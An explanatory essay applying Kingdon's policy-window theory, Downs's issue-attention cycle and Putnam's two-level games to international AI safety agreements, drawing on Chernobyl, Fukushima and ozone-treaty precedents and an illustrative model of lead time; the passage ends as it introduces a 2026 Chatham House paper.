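# How policy windows for AI safety coordination open, get used, and close

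## What a policy window is

A policy window is a short period in which governments will act on a problem they would normally leave alone, and a proposal that had no political chance a few months earlier can pass. The American political scientist John Kingdon gave the idea its standard form in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a book about why some subjects get to the top of a government's agenda and others are neglected. He drew on 247 interviews from 1976 to 1979, which Mucciaroni reports were mainly with people working on US federal health and transport policy. Political scientists now call his account the multiple streams framework, and DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (2024), found more than 30,000 citations of the book on Google Scholar.

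People who study the risks of advanced AI took up the idea because they want agreements that governments ordinarily refuse. AI safety coordination means states acting together to lower the chance that AI systems cause catastrophic harm, whether through accident, misuse or a loss of human control. Rivals would have to share information about a technology they are competing over, or accept limits on it. Perry and Uuk (2019) argue in *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process* that if only governments can solve a problem such as an arms race, the solution has to wait for a window, so it is important to know how many windows there will be.

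### The three streams

Kingdon built on the work of Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen, who in 1972 described universities and similar bodies as "organized anarchies". In their account, these organisations have vague goals, members who drift in and out, and too little time, so problems and solutions end up mixed together like rubbish in a can. Kingdon thought Washington worked in much the same way. Officials there also face ambiguity that more information can't resolve. Perry and Uuk repeat an example from Nikolaos Zahariadis, one of the theory's main developers. A government can learn from research how AIDS spreads, but research can't settle whether AIDS is a health, educational, political or moral issue, so people have to decide that by argument.

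Kingdon saw three flows of activity within this disorder. One of them, the problem stream, consists of the conditions that compete for officials' attention. Many bad conditions never count as problems because nobody thinks that government could or should do anything about them. A worsening statistic, bad news about an existing programme, or a focusing event (a sudden, visible event such as a disaster) can change that. How a problem is labelled also affects what government has to do about it. If disabled people's lack of access to buses is a transport problem, a city can buy some special vans, but if it is a civil rights problem, the city has to upgrade its whole bus and subway system at far greater cost.

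In the policy stream, specialists work out possible answers. Civil servants, academics and interest groups float, criticise and recombine ideas in what Kingdon called a "primeval soup". The few ideas that survive are technically workable, affordable, and compatible with the values of the people who would have to adopt them. Getting an idea to that point can take years.

The politics stream covers the national mood, pressure from organised interests, and turnover in office. A new administration can quickly make an old proposal respectable or end its chances.

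In this theory, these streams run largely independently of one another, so a solution is often older than the problem it ends up attached to. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) suggest that it may have to be, because attention often jumps to another problem before anyone has had time to consider options from scratch.

### How a window opens

A policy window is a period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political moment can be joined, which Kingdon called coupling. It opens when the problem or politics stream changes. The summary of his book at Commons Library gives examples of such changes, including a new problem (or a new definition of an old one), a change of government, and a shift in the national mood.

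Some of these changes are predictable. Officials can prepare a text for an election, a summit or the expiry of a treaty because they know the date, and with an expiring treaty, everyone also knows the day the window closes. Other changes, such as accidents and coups, are unpredictable, so preparing for them means keeping a proposal ready for years without knowing whether a window will open. This is expensive and hard to justify to funders.

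*Foreign policy entrepreneurs, policy windows, and ‘pragmatic engagement’*, a study of the Obama administration's 2009 turn towards military-run Myanmar, argues that windows can be small or large and may be harder to exploit than the well-known success stories suggest. The study covers one government's policy shift, whereas an international agreement needs several governments to be ready at the same time.

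Coupling has to be done by someone, and Kingdon calls the people who do it policy entrepreneurs. They may be in or out of office, and they invest time, energy and reputation in getting a particular proposal adopted. *The opening of a policy window* (Crossley, 2022) begins with a policy analyst from Kingdon's interviews, who compared them to "surfers waiting for the big wave", who will miss it if they aren't ready to paddle when it arrives.

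Sources disagree about how much credit the surfer deserves. Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* takes the image to mean that the environment matters more than anything entrepreneurs do. Perry and Uuk give entrepreneurs a larger role, describing how they influence officials who are short of time and unsure what they want, for example by presenting a policy option as a loss compared with the status quo, since officials dislike losses, or by getting a large decision passed in small steps that each look harmless. Even on this view, entrepreneurs can do little without preparation. Winkel and Leipold (2016), in a passage reproduced in *Policy Windows*, hold that both the solution and the argument linking it to a problem must exist before the window opens.

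Kingdon described "spillover", in which a reform in one field makes a similar reform in a related field more likely. For example, airline deregulation in the United States helped the deregulation of trucking.

### Why windows close

In Kingdon's account, a window can close while the problem is as bad as ever. People may believe they have dealt with it. They may have tried, failed, and decided to spend their effort elsewhere. The crisis that drew their attention may pass, or the official who cared may leave office. Sometimes no single proposal attracts enough support. The first of these reasons is a difficulty for anyone who wants a strong agreement, because a vague declaration may be as effective as a strict treaty at convincing people that the problem is solved.

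A failed attempt can also close a window. Bill Clinton made health care reform a priority of his 1992 campaign, and the window closed when his administration could not pass the bill. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* quotes Kingdon as saying that people who miss a chance must "bide their time" until the next one. Cairney and Zahariadis write that many windows for major change open but most close before anyone can exploit them. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) adds that even when a workable solution exists, the window can close before there is enough evidence for it.

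Twelve years before Kingdon's book, the economist Anthony Downs had described how public attention drains away. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, argued that interest in American domestic problems follows an "issue-attention cycle" of five stages, which owes little to changes in the problems themselves:

1. Before the public notices, conditions are bad, usually worse than they will be later, and only some experts and interest groups worry.
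2. A dramatic series of events brings alarm, together with euphoric confidence that society can solve the problem soon.
3. People gradually realise what a solution would cost. It needs money and sacrifice, and part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit millions, as smog comes from cars that people want to drive.
4. Interest declines. Some people get discouraged, others feel threatened and suppress the thought, others are bored, and by now some newer issue is usually causing alarm.
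5. The issue enters a long twilight, with occasional revivals.

Downs's account adds a mechanism to Kingdon's list of ways a window closes. A crisis can pass by itself, but Downs argues that looking seriously at the solution also helps end the enthusiasm, so the window starts to close about when the detailed work begins.

Downs wrote that new institutions and programmes from the alarmed stage almost always persist and often go on having some effect. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which outlived the public's interest in the "War on Poverty". *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), a later test of the idea, found that government reorganisation peaks either during the period of greatest public concern or just after it. If that holds for AI, the months around a peak of alarm are the time to found bodies that can keep working after the public loses interest.

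It is unclear whether the cycle applies to AI. Downs expected it for problems that harm only a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and do not stay exciting. Catastrophic risk from AI seems to meet the second condition, and it is an extreme case of the first because the worst harm lies in the future. It is less clear whether people will ever get bored of AI. Downs was also writing about voters in one country, whereas diplomats can negotiate for years without public attention.

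Political scientists use two related terms that are easy to confuse with a policy window. A critical juncture is a moment when choices set institutions on a path that is hard to leave, so the term implies a lasting result, while a window is only an opportunity and may pass without effect. Punctuated equilibrium is a pattern over decades. *Punctuated Equilibrium* describes most policies as staying the same for long periods while some change very quickly and dramatically. A window is one of the moments when such a change can happen.

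### What governments could agree on

A window is always a window for some proposal, and proposals for AI safety coordination differ enormously in what they ask of states. From weakest to strongest, the main forms are these:

1. **Talks.** Officials or scientists from rival states meet and compare their views of the risks. Nobody has to give anything up.
2. **Incident warnings.** Governments agree on a line by which they tell each other about serious AI incidents. The price is some embarrassment and some secrecy.
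3. **Shared testing standards.** Governments settle on common ways of testing AI systems for dangerous abilities or behaviour, so that a result from one country means something in another.
4. **Agreed prohibitions.** States promise not to build or use certain systems, or not to hand certain decisions to AI. Such a promise can exist without any way of checking it.
5. **Verified limits on development.** States cap the systems that anyone may build, and each party has the means to check that the others are complying.

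Most of this range had already appeared in print when Perry and Uuk surveyed the literature in 2019. Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2018) proposed an international forum to discuss AI and help set standards, though they did not have artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) in mind. Wilson (2013) called for a treaty on research into such systems, and Joy (2000) called for a complete moratorium. Shulman (2009) and Dewey (2015) went as far as proposing a global surveillance regime to watch for rogue projects.

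Perry and Uuk suggest that such policies have a strategic order. Advocates might begin with measures that require little political capital, do little damage if they fail, or make later measures easier, such as an advisory body. Kingdon's list also gives a reason against starting this way, since a modest first step may persuade governments that they have dealt with the matter. In a very short window, a nominally stronger measure may also be easier to adopt than a weaker one. A bare prohibition needs a few sentences and a political decision, while a testing standard needs technical work that nobody can finish in a week.

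### The problem of hindsight

The main criticism of Kingdon's theory is that people identify windows only after the fact. Anyone who looks backwards from a treaty can find a problem, a proposal and a favourable moment that came together shortly before it. If nothing was signed, they can say the window was never open. Used this way, the theory fits either outcome, so it can't explain why one happened rather than the other. Greer (2016), in *John W. Kingdon*, describes coupling and the window as potentially the most theoretically difficult parts of Kingdon's book. DeLeo and colleagues report related complaints that many applications of the theory lack rigour and fail to define or measure key concepts consistently. They quote a review of more than 300 articles by Jones and colleagues (2016), which found that analysts use Kingdon's vocabulary without shared definitions.

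Nicole Herweg, Nikolaos Zahariadis and Reimut Zohlnhöfer answered by restating the theory as testable hypotheses. Their central hypothesis is that a subject becomes more likely to reach the agenda when a window opens, the three streams are ready, and a policy entrepreneur pushes for the change. Testing it requires separate evidence for each of these conditions. An election or a disaster counts as the opening whether or not any policy follows, so researchers can find windows that opened but led to no policy, which the backward-looking method never does.

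This solves much of the problem, but deciding what counts as "ready" still takes judgement, and a claim about likelihood needs many cases, including failures. Most of the existing cases are about other subjects. DeLeo and colleagues found 334 articles from 2014 to 2022 that applied the framework. Health, governance, the environment, education, economics and energy made up 81% of them, while foreign relations, defence and technology shared the remaining 19% with a dozen other fields. For international agreements on AI, the theory is therefore more useful as a checklist than as a forecast. The dating rule still applies, so a window opens on the date of the shock or scheduled event, not the date of the resulting agreement.

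### Two early applications to AI

Perry and Uuk were among the first to apply the framework to catastrophic AI risk. They complained that researchers had written a lot about which policies governments should adopt but very little about how governments come to adopt them. As an example of a focusing event, they cited the program AlphaGo's defeat of the Go champion Lee Sedol, which drew particular attention in China. They also warned that a "Sputnik moment" can lead to an arms race as easily as to cooperation. They argued that the politics stream should shape the proposal, since a nationalist government will probably not want a bigger role for the United Nations but might accept a bilateral arrangement to reduce the risk of accidents.

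They worried that few groups had a reason to organise around AI risk, which seemed to them remote, costly and abstract. They suggested that advocates could gain access to officials by working on nearer-term problems first. The essay has no data and poses many of its points as questions. It is still useful as a description of the policy stream in 2019, because it shows that people had policy ideas but had hardly thought about how to get them adopted.

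In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Daniel Schiff (2023) studied the strategic AI documents for 2016 to 2020 that the US federal government had collected on AI.gov. He dropped one duplicate and two that barely discussed AI, then coded the remaining 63, about 2,300 pages, paragraph by paragraph for problems, solutions, focusing events and ways of framing the issue. He sorted most of these into "traditional" ones, about economic growth, technical progress and geopolitical competition, and "transformative" ones, about social and ethical harm, with a hybrid class for topics such as safety and privacy.

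Schiff found an ethical framing in 57 of the 63 documents, but it was dominant in only 12, compared with 40 for innovation. Almost 96% of the focusing events were traditional. The documents hardly mentioned scandals over biased facial recognition, crashes of self-driving cars, or the public warnings of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. The most common "problem" was the need to realise AI's benefits. Cooperation ranked near the top among solutions, but this overwhelmingly meant cooperation between government and industry. Artificial general intelligence came up less than once per document on average, and Schiff left it out of the analysis of problems.

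These figures and Perry and Uuk's survey together suggest a policy stream without a problem stream. Proposals for a treaty had existed for years, but the executive branch of the leading AI power seems to have scarcely recognised the danger the treaty was meant to address. Schiff coded everything himself, however, so we don't know whether a second reader would have agreed, and documents from executive agencies show little of what happened in Congress or in private meetings.

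His explanation uses Kingdon's criteria for which ideas survive. Technical fixes for privacy or bias looked feasible and fitted American values, whereas sweeping reform did not. Even on standards, the Commerce Department and its standards institute wrote in 2019 that it was unclear whether the scientific basis for ethical requirements existed yet.

Schiff concluded that the policy window was "not yet closed". He used the term for a span of several years in which an agenda was forming, a much looser sense than Kingdon's brief opening and an example of the drifting definitions that critics complain about. He thought deeper change in how the United States treats new technology might take long persuasion, new decision-makers, or "an unprecedented crisis".

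## Why an international window is harder to open and use

As Cairney and Zahariadis note, Kingdon's original analysis described policymaking in a single government, at the US federal level. A US-China agreement on AI would need both governments to recognise a problem and be willing to act at the same time, and to accept the same proposal. Each side would also have to judge whether political conditions in the other country will stay stable long enough for it to keep its promises.

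### Bargaining at two tables

The standard account of this difficulty is Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), which describes international negotiation as a two-level game. A leader bargains with foreign counterparts at one table (Level I) and faces legislators, agencies, interest groups and their own political advisers at the other (Level II). A move that makes sense at one table can be ruinous for the leader at the other.

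Putnam's main example is the Bonn economic summit of 1978. West Germany promised extra spending worth 1% of its national product, Japan promised faster growth, and the United States promised to free domestic oil prices. The governments kept almost all of these promises. Putnam argues that in each capital a powerful minority already wanted the policy but needed foreign pressure to win the argument at home, so no government was simply giving way to foreigners. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt, for example, privately favoured the stimulus and "let himself be pushed" into it.

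A country's win-set is the set of all agreements that its domestic players would approve in a yes-or-no vote. A deal between two countries is possible only where their win-sets overlap. Both countries have to approve the same text, so a legislature that amends it reopens the talks. In these terms, an international policy window is a period in which the win-sets overlap.

Putnam's account also suggests how a shock could create such an overlap. People voting on an agreement compare it with having no agreement, and the less they would lose by having none, the fewer deals they will accept. A frightening AI accident makes having no agreement look worse, but it has to do so in both countries. Large, self-sufficient states tend to have small win-sets anyway, and the American one is smaller still because 34 of the 100 senators can block a treaty. Groups facing concentrated losses also have more influence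 over approval than those with a diffuse interest. This matters for any cap on AI development, because the losses would fall on a few companies and the benefit would be spread over everyone.

A small win-set (the range of deals that could be approved at home) makes agreement less likely, but it is useful in bargaining because a negotiator can say that a concession would never pass. During the Panama Canal talks, the Americans repeatedly told the Panamanians that any treaty had to satisfy 67 senators. If both sides do this, their win-sets may not overlap at all, or they may spend much of a short window finding out which constraints are real.

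Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government that could comply with an agreement cheats, from involuntary defection, in which a government means to comply but can't get the agreement approved at home. For example, the United States agreed in the Kennedy Round of trade talks to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused to approve the change. Verification, or checking that the other parties are keeping an agreement, is mostly a remedy for cheating and doesn't help a government win approval at home.

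Domestic division can sometimes make an international deal easier to reach. In Putnam's example, 45% of voters like deal A but would rather have no deal than deal B, another 45% feel the reverse, and the remaining 10% prefer either deal to none. Either deal would then pass with 55%. If 90% liked only A, a foreign government that could accept only B would have no chance of a deal. But the example assumes a simple majority, and under the Senate's two-thirds rule neither deal would pass in the divided country.

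Domestic division also helps only when some people at home want what foreign governments are asking for. Putnam thinks this is usually not the case in arms talks, since nobody complains that a treaty cuts the opponent's weapons too much. People at home then disagree mainly about how much to risk a deadlock, and the hawks make agreement harder. It isn't obvious which pattern AI would follow. If both publics see AI as an arms race, negotiations over it will resemble arms talks. If each country has groups that want limits on AI for their own reasons, a bargain like the one at Bonn becomes possible.

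### Agenda, decision and ratification

Kingdon was explaining how subjects get onto an agenda, which is only an early step towards adopting a policy. DeLeo and colleagues describe later work that extends the theory to decision-making, implementation and international organisations. Herweg and colleagues distinguish an agenda window from a decision window, with a separate act of coupling in each. The European Union's 2013 reform of its cohesion policy, which funds regional development, had both windows. The European Commission pushed for the reform in the agenda window, and a group of member states took over in the decision window and changed the focus of the proposals.

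An agreement between states usually has to pass through three stages, and each needs its own window:

- **Agenda.** The governments accept that the problem is worth negotiating about. An alarming event can be enough for this.
- **Decision.** Negotiators settle on a single text. They need a ready proposal, and leaders who will spend political capital on it in the same months.
- **Ratification.** Each state gives the domestic approval that makes a signed treaty binding on it. The people who decide may have had no part in the talks, and an election may have replaced the leader who signed.

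Conditions that help at one stage can do harm at another. Publicity gets a subject onto the agenda, but Putnam observes that it also brings in groups that worry less about the talks failing. This shrinks the win-set, the range of agreements that could win domestic approval, and is one reason diplomats like secrecy. An arms-for-hostages deal that the American and Iranian governments both seem to have wanted collapsed as soon as it became public. Woodrow Wilson instead sought publicity in 1919, touring the United States to rouse support for the Treaty of Versailles, but he failed.

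Governments can avoid ratification by acting without a treaty. The American and Soviet presidents did this when each announced nuclear cuts within seven weeks of the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991. START II and the nuclear test ban were treaties, and both stalled after they were signed.

An AI agreement could fail in Beijing after it is signed, even though China has no equivalent of the US Senate's treaty vote. Putnam uses "ratification" broadly, to mean any domestic process that an agreement needs in order to take effect, such as the Japanese military's special role in approving the London Naval Treaty in 1930. Dictatorships have ratification in this sense too. On 7 December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced at the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by half a million soldiers. *Why Arms Control Is (Almost) Dead* (Kühn 2020) treats this announcement as the start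 of arms control's "golden age". There was little visible resistance in Moscow until officials had to carry the policy out. That resistance then contributed to the foreign minister's resignation and to the 1991 coup attempt.

### Entrepreneurs in foreign policy

Most research on policy windows in foreign policy looks at one government changing course. In *The multiple streams approach in foreign policy*, Blavoukos asks whether Kingdon's theory applies to foreign policy, using the Greek-Turkish rapprochement of the late 1990s and the talks that led to the Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestinians. *Policy Entrepreneurs and Foreign Policy Change*, a separate 2013 study of the Greek-Turkish case, adds the idea of entry barriers, which are features of a country's politics and institutions that keep would-be reformers away from decisions. A security crisis gives reformers a better chance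 when it exposes the failure of the old policy.

*Foreign policy entrepreneurs, policy windows, and ‘pragmatic engagement’*, a study of Obama's Myanmar policy, lists four things that affect the size of a window: the positions entrepreneurs hold and whom they can reach, how contested the existing policy already is, geopolitical pressure, and the ideas that guide foreign policy. An AI proposal could benefit from existing policy being contested and still fail because its supporters can't reach the people making the decision.

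Jeffrey Checkel's work on Gorbachev's advisers covers the closest precedent for AI coordination, in which a rival power decided to cooperate on security. Soviet foreign policy specialists had developed a less hostile view of international affairs, which became part of Gorbachev's "new thinking". Checkel argues that this view's influence depended on individual policy entrepreneurs and on open windows, and that the international environment partly determined how wide those windows were.

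He compares the mid-1980s with the 1960s, when early forms of the same ideas already existed but Soviet institutions insulated the leadership from the people who held them. The ideas could be used only about twenty years later, when, he says, the foreign policy crisis was deeper, the window was wider, and the specialists had closer ties to the leadership.

A reviewer of Checkel's book doubted that the crisis was deeper in 1985 than in 1968, and thought Checkel had neglected the growing disillusionment with the Soviet economy. The objection is serious because, if the main evidence for a wider window is that policy changed, the comparison repeats the problem of hindsight. The evidence about access is easier to check, since historians can establish who advised whom.

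The political scientist Janice Gross Stein argues that Gorbachev learned from failure by trial and error, and that he could do so partly because he had few fixed commitments on security and was open to experts. Her explanation is compatible with much of Checkel's, but it makes the window depend more on the leader himself. Advisers with a good proposal and excellent access would have achieved less under a leader whose mind was made up.

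### An illustrative model of lead time

A simple model helps show how much is lost by needing two governments. Its numbers are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them from data on AI diplomacy.

Suppose that the length of a window follows an exponential distribution with mean *D*. This means that an open window has the same chance of closing next month however long it has already been open. Let *L* be the lead time, the time from the opening of the window until a workable agreement can be adopted. The chance that the window lasts long enough is then

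P = exp(−*L*/*D*).

If windows last 6 months on average, an agreement that takes 18 months has a chance of exp(−3), or about 5%, of being finished before the window closes. If preparation cuts the lead time to 3 months, the chance is exp(−0.5), or 61%. Only the ratio of lead time (*L*) to average window length (*D*) matters, so halving the lead time raises the chance as much as doubling the average window length. Governments and advocates usually have more control over the lead time.

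Now suppose that two governments have independent windows with the same mean, and that both are open today. An agreement needs both to last, so the two chances multiply:

P = exp(−*L*/*D*) × exp(−*L*/*D*) = exp(−2*L*/*D*).

The shared window closes when either government's window does, so it lasts 3 months on average instead of 6. If an agreement takes 3 months to prepare, the chance that the window is still open when it is ready is 37%, compared with 61% for a single government. To get back to 61%, the two governments would need an agreement ready in six weeks.

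They also have to be open at the same time. If each is open a quarter of the time, independently of the other, both are open a sixteenth of the time. The rest of the table follows from these assumptions.

| | One government | Two independent governments |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time open | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Average length of a window | 6 months | 3 months |
| Average time from one opening to the next | 2 years | 4 years |
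| Chance that a window lasts 3 months | 61% | 37% |
| Chance that a window lasts 18 months | 5% | 0.2% |
| Average time between windows that last 3 months | 3.3 years | 10.9 years |

Ratification further lowers the chance that the windows stay open long enough, if it depends on the same political conditions. If two governments need 3 months to settle a text and 6 more to ratify it, the chance falls from 37% to exp(−3), or about 5%. Adding governments also lowers it. With five independent governments and a 3-month lead time, the chance is 8% even if all five windows are open at the start. Kühn expects the next arms control agreement to need more parties than the old US-Soviet ones did. On this model, that is a good reason to begin with the smallest group whose agreement would be useful.

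### Where the model goes wrong

The least realistic assumption is that the windows open and close independently. One accident can alarm several governments at once, and talks at one level of government can affect policy at another. Rietig's *Multilevel reinforcing dynamics* revises Kingdon's framework for this reason, using European renewable energy policy to argue that national, European and international policymaking depend on one another. If the two windows in the example have a correlation of 0.5, they are both open about 16% of the time, compared with 6% if they are independent. If they always open and close together, the figures are the same as for one government.

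Correlation can also be negative. A demonstration of a rival's AI might make one government want limits and the other want to press its advantage. In the example, a correlation of about −0.33 is enough to keep the two windows from ever overlapping. Governments can lose interest separately, too. Kühn describes Washington turning from Russia to terrorism after September 2001 and later to China, while Moscow under Vladimir Putin concentrated on recovering its strength and influence over its neighbours.

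The rate at which real windows close also changes over time. Downs's issue-attention cycle suggests that the risk of closing rises once people learn what they would have to give up for a solution. If the risk rises steadily (a Weibull distribution with shape 2, a standard choice) and the average window is still 6 months, one government has an 82% chance of getting at least 3 months and less than a 0.1% chance of getting 18. A scheduled deadline widens this gap further, because a window of exactly 6 months is always long enough for the fast agreement and never long enough for the slow one.

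Uncertainty about what kind of window has opened, by contrast, improves the odds for slow agreements. Suppose half of all windows last 1 month on average and the other half 11 months, which keeps the overall mean at 6. The chance that a window lasts at least 3 months falls to 41%, but the chance that it lasts at least 18 rises to 10%. A slow project then makes more sense if a window has already survived its first few months, because it is probably one of the long ones. All of these versions still favour a short lead time, but the odds of success with a long one differ between them.

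The model also treats the length of a window as outside governments' control, whereas Putnam's negotiators try to change it. They lobby the other country's legislators, offer concessions aimed at its undecided voters, and try to make their counterpart more popular at home. In 1977 the International Monetary Fund's negotiator met Italian unions and left-wing leaders who opposed an austerity programme, then added long-term investment to the proposal without dropping the short-term demands. The Communists supported the revised deal until a split in their party ended that support. *The ratification premium* similarly argues that American presidents with a dovish reputation can get around domestic constraints by striking deals with other members of the political elite.

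Putnam and Kühn seem to disagree about whether bringing other issues into a negotiation helps prolong a window. Putnam argues that linkage made the Bonn agreement possible because it offered domestic groups benefits that no purely domestic deal could provide. Kühn blames linkage for deadlocks, as when Russia tied short-range nuclear weapons to its dispute over American missile defences in Europe. The effect probably depends on what the parties add. A benefit that wins over undecided groups enlarges the win-set, the range of deals that could win domestic approval, while adding a second dispute gives opponents another reason to vote no. Bringing export controls on AI chips into a US-China negotiation could have either effect, depending on who in each country has to approve the deal.

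All of these methods require governments to understand the other side's domestic politics well, and they usually don't. Putnam found that the negotiators at Bonn were usually wrong about politics abroad. Most American officials missed Schmidt's strategy, even though West Germany was an ally.

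## How accidents and demonstrations open windows

A shock that alarms two rival governments at once can open a policy window in both countries. People who want AI agreements therefore pay close attention to warning shots, which are events short of catastrophe that make a larger future danger credible. A warning shot may be an accident, a scientific discovery or a demonstration of what a new technology can do.

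In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to explain why some focusing events change policy and others don't. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, a later overview, adds that such events can reveal future harms as well as present ones, and that their effects depend on the time and the policy field. So the size of a disaster is not enough to predict how governments will respond.

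### From the event to the opening

An event opens a policy window in roughly five steps. First, people suffer harm or discover a danger. Someone then traces it to a source. Officials, experts and journalists come to describe it as either an isolated failure or a danger that other countries share. Citizens and affected governments press leaders to act. Finally, the leaders need a forum where they can agree on a text. The process can stop at any step.

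The Chernobyl accident went through all five steps in less than four weeks. The reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected abnormal radiation, and Moscow admitted the accident under Swedish pressure. Its initial silence made the international problem easy to identify, since no general treaty obliged a state to warn others about a radioactive cloud. On 21 May the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a Vienna-based body that included both superpowers, decided to convene experts to draft two agreements.

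### Three nuclear accidents

Seven years earlier, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released very little radioactivity, and no other country suffered harm. The United States also told other governments about it quickly, so nobody abroad had much reason to complain of secrecy. The quick notice was partly luck. According to the National Archives' *International Aspects of the Three Mile Island Incident I* (2018), the State Department had sent its missions a list of contacts at foreign nuclear regulators just nine weeks before the accident.

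The accident did not lead to a treaty, partly because governments judged that one would take too long. Another reason, and one commonly given, is that the accident exposed American failings, which Americans could fix at home. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006) describes a joint proposal by the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States for a convention on nuclear safety and emergency assistance. Governments had already given up on an assistance agreement in the 1960s. This time they decided that the IAEA should first write advisory guidelines, which negotiators might later use for a binding text. The agency published guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985.

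After Chernobyl, negotiators therefore had something to start from, and they could also draw on agreements between neighbouring European countries. According to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), experts from 62 states met in Vienna on 21 July 1986 and had adopted two draft conventions by consensus by 15 August. One required states to give early notice of nuclear accidents, and the other dealt with assistance. A special session of the IAEA's members adopted both on 26 September, five months to the day after the explosion. The Swedish expert called the result a greater success than anyone could have expected.

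The drafters also made ratification easy. The notification convention would take effect thirty days after only three states had consented to it, and a state could consent by signature alone. It entered into force on 27 October. A state could also declare that it would apply the convention provisionally before it was bound.

To agree this quickly, negotiators accepted a narrow text. The duty to notify covers accidents that have caused, or may cause, a release across a border that could matter for another state's radiological safety. Italy's expert objected that this left the judgement to the country that had the accident, and reserved his government's position. Switzerland's expert wanted a simpler rule, that a government should notify others if it has taken measures to protect its own population. France thought that states kept an implicit right to withhold information for national security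 reasons.

The hardest dispute was over whether the convention should cover nuclear weapons accidents and tests. Many experts wanted it to, but the Iranian expert reported that two countries had blocked this. The compromise was an article under which states "may" give notice of other accidents. *International Atomic Energy Agency* (Szasz, 2017) lists statements in which all five nuclear powers pledged to apply the convention voluntarily to all their nuclear activities. The binding part did cover military reactors, which the Swiss expert considered an important advance.

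An AI incident channel would require the same choice about what triggers a report. If the government that hosts the AI company decides whether an incident could affect anyone else, it can stay silent in the cases where others most want to know.

Work continued after the window that opened in 1986, but much more slowly. Governments adopted a convention on nuclear safety only in 1994, and reforming the rules on liability for nuclear damage took from 1988 to 2004. Norbert Pelzer, a contributor to the joint OECD-IAEA volume, calls the safety treaty an "incentive convention", a mixture of binding and non-binding elements, and says states accept no other kind in this field. The early-notification duty has lasted. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties, including four international organisations.

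The Fukushima accident suggests that preparation is not enough. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused three meltdowns at the Japanese plant, and more than 160,000 people fled. Like Chernobyl, it received the highest rating on the international scale for nuclear accidents. Everyone knew where the radiation came from, and the IAEA was larger and more experienced than in 1986. Three months later, at a ministerial conference in June, participants suggested making the IAEA's safety reviews mandatory for every country with nuclear power plants and publishing the results. The agency's head, Yukiya Amano, also wanted inspections of a tenth of the world's plants within three years.

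Neither proposal survived the summer. By late August the agency was on its third draft and, according to Reuters' *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened* (2011), was seeking a compromise between states that wanted more binding rules and states that wanted safety to remain a national responsibility. The plan the board approved on 13 September allowed safety checks only "upon request", DW's *'Too weak'* (2011) reported. Diplomats mainly blamed American pressure, according to Energy Daily's *Post Fukushima UN action plan approved*, and Switzerland called the result a considerable step backwards from what many states had wanted in June.

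In December 2013 Switzerland tried again, proposing an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety that would have set stricter aims for the design and construction of plants. Diplomats quoted in Reuters' *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* said the United States and Russia opposed it. Swissinfo noted that the two countries were working together against the amendment while their relations were at a post-Cold War low over Ukraine. The United States generated more nuclear power than any other country, and Russia exported the most reactors. In February 2015, nearly four years after the accident, the parties adopted the non-binding Vienna Declaration instead.

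The responses to Chernobyl and Fukushima took about the same time, five and six months respectively, but the response to Fukushima was weaker, for two plausible reasons. In 2011 the serious contamination stayed mostly within Japan, so other governments had less reason to see themselves as victims. Reformers were also asking for much more. The 1986 conventions obliged governments to share information and cooperate on assistance, whereas the Fukushima proposals would have sent inspectors into their power stations or made operators spend money on old reactors. The history of the 1994 convention suggests that the 1986 negotiators might well have failed too if they had tried for mandatory inspections.

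### The ozone hole

The ozone case began in 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. The chemical industry resisted regulation for about a decade. Meanwhile, the UN Environment Programme brought governments together to negotiate, and in Vienna in March 1985 they adopted a framework convention that set no limits on CFCs.

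Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The forum already existed, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol, with binding cuts, in September 1987. Political obstacles had also shrunk. The chemical company DuPont came to support international limits as substitutes began to look commercially attractive. US Secretary of State George Shultz backed a strong treaty, although the administration generally disliked regulation. Mostafa Tolba, who led the UN programme, brokered compromises between governments.

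The ozone treaty is a closer precedent for a cap on AI development than the nuclear cases because it limited a profitable product. But the limits became acceptable when the main producer could expect to make money under them. There is no obvious equivalent for an AI company that has to stop building its most capable systems.

The drafters also relied less on any one window by letting governments start with partial cuts and tighten them as evidence came in. Governments therefore didn't need a new crisis for each step. They have since phased out about 98% of these substances compared with 1990 levels.

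By 1987, most atmospheric scientists accepted that CFCs could damage ozone, but they still disagreed about what had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Research aircraft were taking the decisive measurements over Antarctica in the same weeks that delegates were finishing the Montreal Protocol. Governments were confident enough that CFCs could damage ozone to act before they had proof of what caused the hole that had alarmed them.

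### Banks, ransomware and a pandemic

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a March 2026 paper for the British policy institute Chatham House, examines the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and the COVID-19 pandemic for lessons about a future AI crisis (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026).

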